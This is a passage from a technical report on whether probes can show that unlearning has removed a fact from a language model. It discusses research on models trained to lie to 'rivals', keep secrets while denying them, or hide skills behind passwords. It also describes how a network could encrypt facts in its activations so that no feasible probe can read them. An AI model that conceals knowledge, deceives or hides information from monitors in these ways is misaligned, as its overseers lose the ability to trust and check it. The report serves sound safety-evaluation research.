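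A researcher probing for the scientists' countries of birth could invent people with names typical of the ten countries and run the probe on them. No model can have learned where they were born, so the score would measure how well the probe can predict a country from a name alone. It would not measure how much a model could infer about Marie Curie from other facts it retained, such as that she named an element after Poland.

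## Why a more powerful probe does not settle the question

Linear probes missed the colour of discs in Othello-GPT and the gender information left in altered word vectors, but small non-linear networks found both. Starting with the most powerful probe available makes a failure more informative, because it rules out more of the ways the activations could hold the fact. But if the probe succeeds, it may have computed the answer itself.

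In an extreme case, a researcher could use a second language model to probe the altered model that no longer gives Marie Curie's country of birth. The second model has trained on encyclopaedias, and it learns to tell from the activations which name the altered model has just read. It would answer "Poland" from its own training, and would do the same with a network that had never trained on any text about scientists. Ordinary non-linear probes have a milder form of this problem.

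### Probes that can learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early recurrent language model, for parts of speech, using English text labeled with 45 tags. They also devised a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its tag from training. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

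| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo had sorted words into parts of speech. It isn't evidence against this either, since the probe may not have memorised the tags. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by 12.2 points on the random ones.

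A powerful probe can also produce a misleading negative result. Hewitt and Liang compared part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's second layer with tagging from a recurrent network that had random weights. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo and 96.3% on the untrained network, while a probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.0% on ELMo and 97.1% on the untrained network. A researcher using the untrained network as a baseline and relying on the stronger probe would have concluded that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang attribute this result to words being easier to identify in the untrained network, which lets a probe do well by memorising. Random tags were harder to learn from ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probes there relied more on something ELMo had learned.

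The same figures show a weakness in the method. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's score on random tags, which was 75.7% on the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The probe was the same each time, so this score depends on the activations too. If only the probe were responsible for learning random tags, it should be able to learn them from any representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection to control tasks. Its own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

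Researchers also have to choose what to randomise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's position. One control therefore gives every vector at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they were detecting more than position.

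According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This claim is too strong for facts such as birthplaces. The researcher tests the probe on scientists it has not seen, so if every scientist had a random country, any probe would score at chance, and selectivity would just be the probe's score on the real countries minus chance. The test with invented people would show whether the probe had learned to guess from surnames, but random countries would not, because they break the link between surnames and countries.

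### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

T is the property and R is the activations. H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, H(T | R) is the uncertainty a perfect predictor would have left after seeing them, and H_q(T | R) is the uncertainty a real probe q has left. The activations carry H(T) − H(T | R) of information about the property. H(T) − H_q(T | R) is the lower bound on this information that Belinkov describes, and a better probe brings it closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues reject the question of whether the activations encode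 a property or the probe has learned it, because a probe can only learn to predict the property from the activations if they carry information about it.

They also object to penalising probes that memorise. The best solution to a control task is a list of words with their tags, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at remembering words, even though knowing a language involves remembering many words.

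Proponents of more powerful probes acknowledge that a perfect probe would get the same score on every network that gives each sentence different activations. Processing cannot add information, so activations never contain more information about a property of a sentence, such as its words' parts of speech, than the sentence does. If each sentence produces different activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much. A perfect probe for parts of speech would therefore measure how well sentences determine parts of speech.

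If ten countries are equally likely, any activations that still identify Curie carry the full 3.3 bits about her country of birth, because her name determines it. This is true even in a network with random weights. To extract the country, the probe would need its own list of scientists and their birthplaces. Mutual information between activations and answers is therefore a poor measure of what a model knows. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal avoids this problem because it concerns the weights instead of the activations.

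In practice, even a carefully chosen probe can miss information that the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues probed BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 networks for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. BERT's activations should carry at least as much information about part of speech, because a perfect probe could identify the word from them and look up its fastText vector. But in six of the eleven languages, the estimated information was lower for BERT. In Turkish, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText.

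*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that such a comparison is reliable only when the probes fall short of the best possible predictor by about the same amount, so that their errors cancel. In Turkish, the errors were evidently too different to cancel. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed to define how easily a probe can extract information, and left this to future work.

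### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The family must include predictors that ignore the activations and always give the same probabilities. Then define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) that predictors f in V can reach

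H_V(Y) = the lowest average they can reach while ignoring x

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f(y | x) is the probability the predictor gives to the right answer y, given the activations x. The last line is the usable information, the number of bits by which access to the activations improves the best predictor in the family V. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

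Suppose the activations hold two numbers, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the answer Y is "yes" when they match and "no" when they differ. The best predictor that ignores the activations gives "yes" a probability of ½. Its expected log loss is one bit, so H_V(Y) = 1 for both families below.

A linear probe computes a score c + ua + vb and converts it to a probability of "yes" with the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With u = 1 and c = v = 0, it gives the right answer a probability of 73% in half the cases and 27% in the rest. The average loss is (0.45 + 1.89)/2 = 1.17 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit achieved by ignoring the activations. No other settings do better than 1 bit, because the "yes" and "no" cases have the same average, (0, 0), and Belrose and colleagues' theorem shows that a linear probe then can't improve on a constant prediction. H_V(Y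 | X) is therefore 1, and the linear family can use 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A quadratic probe can also multiply a by b. Their product is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so the score k × ab has the right sign in every case.

| k | Probability given to the right answer | Cost | Information extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.45 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 bits | 0.99 bits |

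As k grows, the cost approaches zero, so the quadratic family can use the full one bit.

If the network's next layer computes ab and stores it as a third number, a linear probe on that layer can extract one bit as well. This raises the usable information from zero to one bit without changing the mutual information. Because computation can create usable information but not mutual information, researchers can measure a difference in usable information between a trained network and its input.

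Usable information also makes a negative result more precise. A failed probe's lower bound of zero on mutual information is uninformative, but zero usable information is a definite finding about the probe family. For linear probes trained on cross-entropy, it means that the classes have the same average representation. Xu and colleagues also prove that estimates of usable information become reliable with enough examples. For typical families, four times as many examples halve the error. Complex families need more data for the same precision.

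One family of probes failing to find a fact does not show that other families would fail too. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information with a property but low usable information about it. Even a quadratic probe would extract nothing from three numbers, each +1 or −1, if the answer depended on their product.

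### When the activations hold an encrypted answer

A network can hold information that no practical probe can recover. Suppose someone builds a network that answers yes-or-no questions, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". They number the questions and choose a long secret key. A formula combines the key with a question's number to produce one bit, called the pad. The early layers encrypt each answer, storing 1 if it differs from the pad and 0 if it matches.

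| Question | Answer | Pad | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations at a middle layer contain the question's number and the stored bit. The later layers have the key in their weights, so they can compute the pad and decrypt the bit, and the network answers every question correctly.

A researcher trains a probe on the middle layer, using questions with known answers. Each answer and its stored bit together determine the pad for that question. But if the formula is good enough, the pads look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, so knowing thousands of them doesn't help predict the next. The probe scores 50% on new questions, whether it is linear or has a billion parameters. The middle layer still carries one full bit of information about each answer, because the question's number and the stored bit together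 determine the answer. A linear probe can read the answer after the later layers have decrypted it.

Formulas of this kind are called pseudorandom functions. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, a preprint by Haralambiev (2026), applies a standard cryptographic assumption to probing. Under this assumption, if a pseudorandom function determines which inputs have a property, no probe that runs in a feasible time can predict the property noticeably better than by guessing.

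A small probe with the key built in could read the fact, but no feasible amount of training on examples would find that probe, so size is not the obstacle here. Xu and colleagues make a similar point with encrypted messages, which have as much mutual information with their subject as the plain text does but give almost no usable information to a reader who cannot decrypt them.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. The later layers also learn from examples, so the key would be as hard for them to learn as it is for the probe. A developer could build one on purpose, though, and training does produce milder codes, such as the small recurrent networks' use of size to store order. An auditor with the weights has an advantage over any probe trained only on activations, because the auditor can decrypt the answer by running the later layers, which contain the key.

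### Choosing a family of probes

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring effort along with accuracy. Suppose one person has the activations and the labels, and another has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits the first person must send for the second to reconstruct all the labels. The message is longer if the probe needs a complicated description or many examples before it predicts well, so a probe that has to memorise random tags requires a long message even if its accuracy is high. The paper reports that this measure works without the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity requires, and tests it on the type of large probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective.

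Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, start instead from the fact that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. They prove that if two language models give the same output scores for every input, then under certain conditions each model's final activations are a linear re-coding of the other's:

x′ = Ax + b

where A is an invertible table of numbers and b is a constant shift. The choice between such models should not decide whether a probe can read a property, so the family of probes should stay the same under re-coding.

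In the earlier example, the answer depended on ab. Suppose another network stores u = a + b and v = a − b instead. A probe that could multiply only different entries would compute uv = a² − b², which is always zero, so it would not detect the answer. A full quadratic probe can also square entries, and (u² − v²)/4 equals ab.

Lee and Kondor also require that adding two probes in the family gives another probe in the family, and that a finite list of basic functions is enough to build them all. They prove that the only families that meet all their conditions are polynomials up to some fixed degree, such as linear probes (degree 1) and quadratic probes (degree 2). On a version of the matching task hidden in 64 numbers, linear probes scored 50.1% and quadratic probes 100%.

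The theorem narrows the choice of probe, but a researcher still has to pick the degree. On a series of harder tasks, Lee and Kondor found that probes one degree too low scored at chance. The result also depends on the second condition. ReLU networks with ten hidden units can absorb any linear re-coding into their first layer, but the theorem still excludes them because adding two of them generally gives a network with 20 hidden units. The proof that equivalent models differ only by a linear re-coding covers the final layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may differ in other ways.

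High-degree probes also need a lot of data. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million coefficients for each possible answer, compared with 4,097 for a linear one. Lee and Kondor therefore also tried a restricted quadratic probe that multiplies just one pair of weighted sums. They used it to detect whether a subject and verb agree in number in Pythia-410M, working from the scores of linear probes on the two words. The linear combination had an AUROC of 0.755, the full quadratic 0.872 and the restricted one 0.955. Every restricted probe is also a full quadratic probe, so the best full quadratic probe must be at least as good, but training overfitted and did not find it. When a powerful probe fails to find information, a simpler one might therefore still find it.

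### Causal tests with unrestricted maps

Researchers can test whether a network uses what a probe finds by changing the activations and watching the output, but this may not settle the question. In one common test, they propose an algorithm that the network may follow. They then look for a reversible map that turns the activations into a new set of numbers, some of which should represent an intermediate value in the algorithm. They replace the numbers for that value with the ones from another input, reverse the map and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they take this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

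*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any non-linear function. Under five fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that performs the task. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that suitable activations at any layer can produce every possible output. The map can then act as a huge lookup table that identifies the input, computes what the algorithm would do, and outputs activations that make the network produce that answer.

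They then showed that training can find maps of this kind even for networks that cannot do the task. In their main language example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to say that Juana received it. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names before choosing one. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm passed the test almost perfectly on Pythia-410M at every stage of training, including before it began. The model itself started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learned it, but the algorithm passed perfectly on versions of them with random weights.

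When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, it no longer worked well, which exposed the problem. This result supports testing probes on facts they were not trained on, as Luo and colleagues did with deleted rules. Such tests still do not rule out that a map or probe has learned general rules of its own.

### Does the network read its activations linearly?

If networks used only information that a linear probe can read, a linear probe would be the right choice, and its failure would mean that the network could not use the information at that point either. This premise has some support. The components of a transformer start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next component can directly use information that is linearly readable. In Othello-GPT, moving the activations along the linear directions for "mine" and "yours" changed the predicted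 moves. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps came close to passing their test only on the fully trained Pythia-410M. During training, the success of the linear maps roughly followed the model's own, unlike the success of the most flexible maps.

But a transformer layer applies a non-linear step after its weighted sums, so it can compute whether two numbers match, just as a small non-linear probe can. Sutter and colleagues note that there is no prior reason to expect non-linear networks to encode everything linearly. The small recurrent networks repeated their sequences almost perfectly without doing so.

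Linear readability also doesn't show that a network uses the information. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe read parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from a network with random weights, which had never learned to use them. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they too may have learned part of it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view in their example but say they cannot justify this formally, and recommend deciding case by case.

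A developer checking whether a fact is gone has reason to try non-linear probes even if the model itself uses only linear information. Someone trying to extract the fact can use any method that works, including one that relies on information the model doesn't use.

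## How much a negative result should count: the cases compared

Further tests overturned seven of the eight negative results in this table.

| Where researchers looked | What failed | Further test | Why the first readout failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors after deletion of one gender direction | Bias score along that direction | Clustering and a newly trained classifier | Probe fault: one fixed direction |
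| Word vectors after 35 rounds of nullspace projection | Linear classifier | Small non-linear network | Present but not linearly accessible |
| Othello-GPT | Linear probe for black and white | Labels changed to "mine" and "yours" | Probe fault: labels |
| Small recurrent networks | Linear and two-layer probes for the whole sequence | Probe that decodes one token at a time | Present but not linearly accessible |
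| Model trained on one biography per person | Nearly linear probe at the name | Same probe just before the employer | Stored but not represented where probed |
| Image classifier after nine more tasks | Its old output layer | Refitted linear probe | Probe out of date, at least in part |
| Zephyr after RMU | Linear probes for the letter of the answer | Retraining on other facts | Stored but not represented where probed, or too faint to read |
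| Transformer long after fine-tuning dropped half its grammar rules | Linear probe fitted on the kept rules | Relearning, which was also slow | Probably removed, except for the topmost rules |

Seven out of eight is not an estimate of how often failed probes mislead, because researchers can publish a paper about overturning a negative result but usually don't follow up on a failed probe that was right.

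In the seven overturned cases, the failure was real but applied to only one kind of readout. Rerunning the same probe with a new random seed would probably have given the same result. The result changed when researchers changed the method, and a change that worked in one case would often have been useless in another. New labels worked for Othello-GPT but not for the small recurrent networks. Refitting would not have helped with Zephyr, whose probes were already newly fitted, and a word vector has no weights to retrain.

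### Fitting a new probe can also cause a failure

Refitting helped with the image classifier, but it can produce a misleading score. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied language models in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. In those conversations the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the labels cannot determine which one the probe learns to read. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that has learned to read the answer will rank those conversations backwards.

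One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned, through rewards, to lie to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a variant where a model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying.

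Jayabahu then tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 different instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on ally conversations for each instruction had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival conversations. A single probe, fitted under one reference instruction and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under all 14. Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 with rivals and the unchanged probe scored 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, so testing only on allies would not have revealed the refitted probe's failure.

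A refitted probe is sometimes better than an unchanged one. Probes fitted on prompts that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work the bit out, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores is safer than choosing one.

### Failure as evidence

A failed probe makes removal more likely, but how much more depends on how often the probe would have failed anyway. Call a fact "hidden" if it is still in the model, whatever the reason a probe might miss it. Bayes' rule then gives

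odds after = odds before × (failure rate on removed facts / failure rate on hidden facts)

where the odds are the probability that the fact is removed divided by the probability that it is hidden.

Suppose that, before probing, a fact is equally likely to have been removed or hidden, and that the probe fails on 95% of removed facts. It succeeds on the other 5% by luck or because clues such as surnames hint at the answer. If it also fails on 60% of hidden facts, the odds of removal after a failure are 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1, and the probability of removal rises from 50% to only 61%. If it fails on just 5% of hidden facts, the odds are 19 to 1 and the probability is 95%.

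| Failure rate on hidden facts | Removed, starting from 50% | Removed, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 15% |
| 30% | 76% | 26% |
| 5% | 95% | 68% |

The last column may be more realistic for unlearning methods that have usually left knowledge in the weights.

With the same figures, a success counts for more than a failure. The probe that misses 60% of hidden facts succeeds on the other 40%, but on only 5% of removed ones. After a success, hiding is therefore eight times as likely as removal, and the probability of removal falls from 50% to 11%.

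Further failed probes add little evidence if they tend to miss the same facts as the first. If a second probe also misses 60% of hidden facts, and its misses are unrelated to the first probe's, two failures raise the probability that the fact was removed from 50% to 71%. If the second probe fails whenever the first does, the probability stays at 61%, the same as after one failure. Linear probes on neighbouring layers are likely to fail together, because the residual stream changes gradually from one layer to the next. A relearning test fails for different reasons, so its failure adds more evidence.

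### Models built to hide what they know

The failure rate on hidden facts matters more but is harder to measure. Researchers need models that certainly have the knowledge but do not show it, and they usually have to build these models.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. Bob, for example, counts a sum as right if its first digit is one too high. Linear probes trained on the correct answers could read them from the activations almost equally well in both cases, with an average AUROC at the last layer of 0.862 with Bob in the prompt and 0.867 with Alice.

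Those probes were trained on correct answers to some of Bob's questions. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. Like Jayabahu's ally probes, these probes could have learned either the truth or the model's answer, since the two agreed in training. The best method reached an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to follow Bob and 0.87 for one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those in later layers were less predictable.

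Results from these models suggest that a linear probe rarely misses hidden knowledge, but results from other models suggest otherwise. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One kind gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but claims to have no information about the user's gender. On questions that depended on the secret, the trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt, so they had clearly learned it.

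Cywiński and colleagues used tools that list the words or features most active inside the model, rather than trained probes, and gave the lists to a smaller model that had to guess the secret. On ordinary questions, the lists usually helped a good deal. Lists from a model without the secret did not help, except where that model could already decode the secret instruction. The secret-keeping model's lists helped less on direct questions about the secret, because that model could refuse to answer without retrieving it, and only some runs represented it. But when the researchers started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", the smaller model guessed correctly more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. How often a readout misses a hidden fact therefore depends on the prompt as well as the readout.

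How much a negative result should count also depends on how the researchers built the model. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of their three kinds of model on little except the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made it unrealistically easy to read. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Anyone who had calibrated a probe on the earlier models would have underestimated how often it fails.

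Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, argue that models trained to lie may be poor stand-ins for models that learned to conceal things in other ways. They suggest using open models from Chinese developers, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. These models are more realistic test cases, but researchers can be less sure what they know, because a model that never mentions a fact may be suppressing it or may never have learned it.

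Researchers can calibrate relearning tests in the same way. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses models that hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, and measures how well different kinds of fine-tuning restore the skill.

None of these models closely resembles one that has gone through unlearning. A model that lies to Bob may still have to work out the truth, whereas RMU scrambles the activations the model would retrieve it from. The linear probes on Zephyr scored near chance even though the model later recovered most of its lost accuracy, so they may have failed on close to 100% of the facts that RMU hid. If a probe fails almost every time, whether a fact is removed or hidden, its failure is almost no evidence that the fact is gone.

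A developer should therefore calibrate on models that hide knowledge by the same method. The model in which Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays comes close. Running a probe on such a model would show how many of the hidden birthdays the probe misses. Building one is not easy, since Deeb and Roger needed many attempts before the unlearning worked. They also say it is unclear how far their results apply to knowledge that becomes hidden in more natural ways.

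### An order of tests

The first two tests come first because the later ones are hard to interpret without them.

1. Run the same probe on the original model, as a positive control. If it succeeds, the labels, the amount of data and the choice of layer were good enough for that model. If it fails, its failure on the altered model means very little.
2. Run it on models that never learned the facts, to allow for what the probe learns by itself and to expose scores that are low because of damage.
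3. Try other layers, tokens and prompts, in case the model represents the fact somewhere else.
4. Try non-linear probes, with the first two tests repeated for each. Their failure excludes the codes that such probes can learn from the available examples.
5. Change the activations and see whether the model can then give the answer. If it can, the fact may have been in the weights all along, with something blocking its retrieval.
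6. Retrain a copy of the model on some of the facts and test it on others. This can bring back facts whatever their form or location, provided that one change uncovers many of them.

A score clearly above the never-trained baseline in any of the last four tests is good evidence that the fact is hidden, and the researcher can usually stop testing.

The second test also requires a researcher to decide how large a difference from the never-trained models is too large. Yong and colleagues worked out the normal range of similarity between their ten retrained networks on six measures, then resampled those networks 10,000 times to allow for their small number. They counted a network as different from a retrained one if it fell outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples. If it fell outside in at most 5%, they reported no sign of a difference, and they treated anything in between as inconclusive.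 To check the procedure, they applied it to another network that had never seen the forgotten class. It showed no sign of a difference on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth. They stress that finding no difference does not certify that a network has forgotten.

The fifth test needs care because the researcher may supply the answer by accident. If someone copies activations from the original model into the altered one and the answer returns, the copied activations may have contained it. Biran and colleagues avoided this by moving a model's own activations from a later layer to an earlier one. A failed intervention is also weak evidence of absence. The secret bit could be read perfectly along one direction in the lying Gemma model's activations, but when Jayabahu added that direction to the activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

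Relearning comes last because it takes the most work, and a limited attempt can fail only because of a poor learning rate. Deeb and Roger tried it on a model trained with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they got about the same accuracy as from fine-tuning the original model.

### A chance score on 157 questions

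A probe can also score at chance because the test is too small to detect what it found. Suppose it answers 157 four-option questions, the size of Deeb and Roger's test sets, and gets 39 right. That is 24.8%, almost exactly what guessing would give. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.248 ± 1.96 × √(0.248 × 0.752/157) = 0.248 ± 0.068

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 18.1% to 31.6%. If the probe can read a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Setting this equal to 31.6% gives a k of about 9%. A score at chance is therefore compatible with a probe that can read 14 of the 157 answers, which may be too many if they concern weapons.

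Whether this matters depends on the positive control. If the same probe scored 64% on the original model, 157 questions are plenty to show that most of the readable information has gone. If it scored 33%, the interval would run from about 26% to 40% and overlap with the modified model's interval, so the test could not reliably distinguish the two models. More questions would narrow both intervals. Deeb and Roger pooled two runs with different test sets, which doubled the number of questions and gave a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points.

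Trying many layers creates the opposite problem, because a researcher who reports only the best layer could mistake luck for knowledge. If the probes on a 32-layer model gave random answers, with unrelated errors, the best one would typically score about 32% on 157 questions. The real figure would be somewhat lower because neighbouring layers make similar errors, but it could still be misleading. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

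### When a bare negative result is informative

A failed probe without any of the other tests can still answer a narrow question. A company that wants to detect lies with a particular linear probe needs to know whether that probe works, and an AUROC of 0.006 shows that it doesn't, whatever the model knows. A failure is also stronger evidence of missing information in word vectors than in a language model, which could hold the information elsewhere.

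A failed probe is useful evidence of removal on its own only if the probe rarely misses knowledge hidden in the same way. If a fact is equally likely to have been removed or hidden, and the probe fails on 95% of removed facts, a failure makes removal at least 90% likely only if the probe misses no more than about 10.6% of hidden facts. A researcher could be 95% confident that the probe was within that limit if it found 27 out of 27 hidden facts, provided that its misses were independent. If the initial chance of removal were 10%, reaching the same 90% would require a miss rate of no more than about 1.2%, and the researcher would need to test the probe on about 250 hidden facts without a miss.

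## What it means to say that a model knows a fact

So far in this report, a model knows a fact if it stores the fact in a way that lets someone recover it without teaching it to the model again. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed other definitions, and a failed probe means something different under each. Two of the models described earlier would know the relevant facts under some definitions but not others. One can complete the biography of Anya Briar Forger, an invented person, including her employer, but cannot answer questions about people like her. The other stopped giving the dates of certain historical events after unlearning, but gives many of those dates again after retraining on other events.

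| Account of knowledge | Does the biography model know Anya's employer? | Does the unlearned model know the dates? | What a failed probe shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Dispositional | Only if her biography is a fair cue | Only if retraining on other dates is a fair test | Little, because it does not test answers |
| Representational | Yes when completing the biography, no when answering questions | Probably not before retraining | Direct evidence, but only for the places probed |
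| Epistemological | Doubtful | Doubtful before retraining | At most that the model lacks a belief |

### Knowledge as information

On the informational account, a model knows a fact if its weights depend on that fact. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long philosophical tradition that explains representation in similar terms, in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. If Anya had worked somewhere else, training would have produced different weights, and someone could in principle have inferred her employer from them. A model stops knowing a fact in this sense when it meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, which is zero mutual information between the weights and the answer.

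Both models therefore know the facts, and a failed probe is almost irrelevant to whether they do, since it reads activations for particular prompts. If the account instead required the activations to carry the information, then by the earlier argument about perfect probes, even a network with random weights would know where Marie Curie came from.

The informational account of knowledge is broad even when applied to weights. The text of a printed biography of Anya also depends on where she works, but few people would say that the paper knows where she works. A developer worried about leaks might still prefer it, because an attacker only needs the information to be in the weights.

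### Knowledge as a disposition

On the dispositional account, a model knows a fact if it would answer correctly under suitable conditions. A glass in packing foam is fragile even though it survives a fall, and a model could likewise know a date that it never gives in ordinary use. Whether the model knows the date then depends on which conditions count as suitable.

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model gives it in response to at least one prompt that includes the original context, but as known only if the model gives it in response to every question without that context. Adding prompts to the first test can therefore only increase the number of encoded facts, and adding questions to the second can only reduce the number of known ones. Anya's employer would count as encoded but not known. When the researchers test encoding, they also don't let the model reason before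 answering, because it might work out a fact that it does not store.

If every condition counted as suitable, a model would count as knowing anything it could be taught. Training on the sentence "Marie Curie came from Poland" will make almost any language model answer correctly, just as most people would speak Finnish after enough lessons, but neither shows that the knowledge was there beforehand. A natural restriction is to allow only conditions that would not produce the right answer in a model that had never learned the fact. Retraining on other facts meets this restriction, at least for Deeb and Roger's invented birth years, which it did not bring out in a model that had never learned them. By this standard, the unlearned model knew many of the birth years before retraining, which only restored its ability to give them.

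One could object that retraining changes the weights, so the model that answers is not the one whose knowledge was in question. Someone who accepts this would allow changes only to the prompt, and would say the unlearned model knows the dates only if some prompt brings them out. The experiments cannot show which definition is right. The prompt-only definition may be enough for a company whose users can change only the prompt, but anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain them.

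### Knowledge as a representation

On the representational account, a model knows a fact only if it has an internal state that stands for it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for activations to represent a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding imagines a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If its activations misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, that would explain the mistake.

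For Harding, activations carry information about a property if someone can find a probe that predicts it well on held-out examples. A failed probe doesn't rule this out, because another probe might do better. Testing whether the network uses the information is harder because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. Harding suggests changing the activations so that the predictions of every successful probe that might plausibly resemble the later layers become less certain, while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged. If the network used the information, its performance should drop. Which probes resemble the later layers is an open question, but Harding provisionally suggests linear probes that are no larger than necessary.

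These conditions are relative to a task, so when extended to facts they give different answers for the biography model on different tasks. When the model completes Anya's biography, the activations just before her employer's name contain that information, and the output layer uses it. When the model is asked about her, the activations apparently do not contain it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes claims about representation less general. It also rejects the condition that a representation must be able to be wrong.

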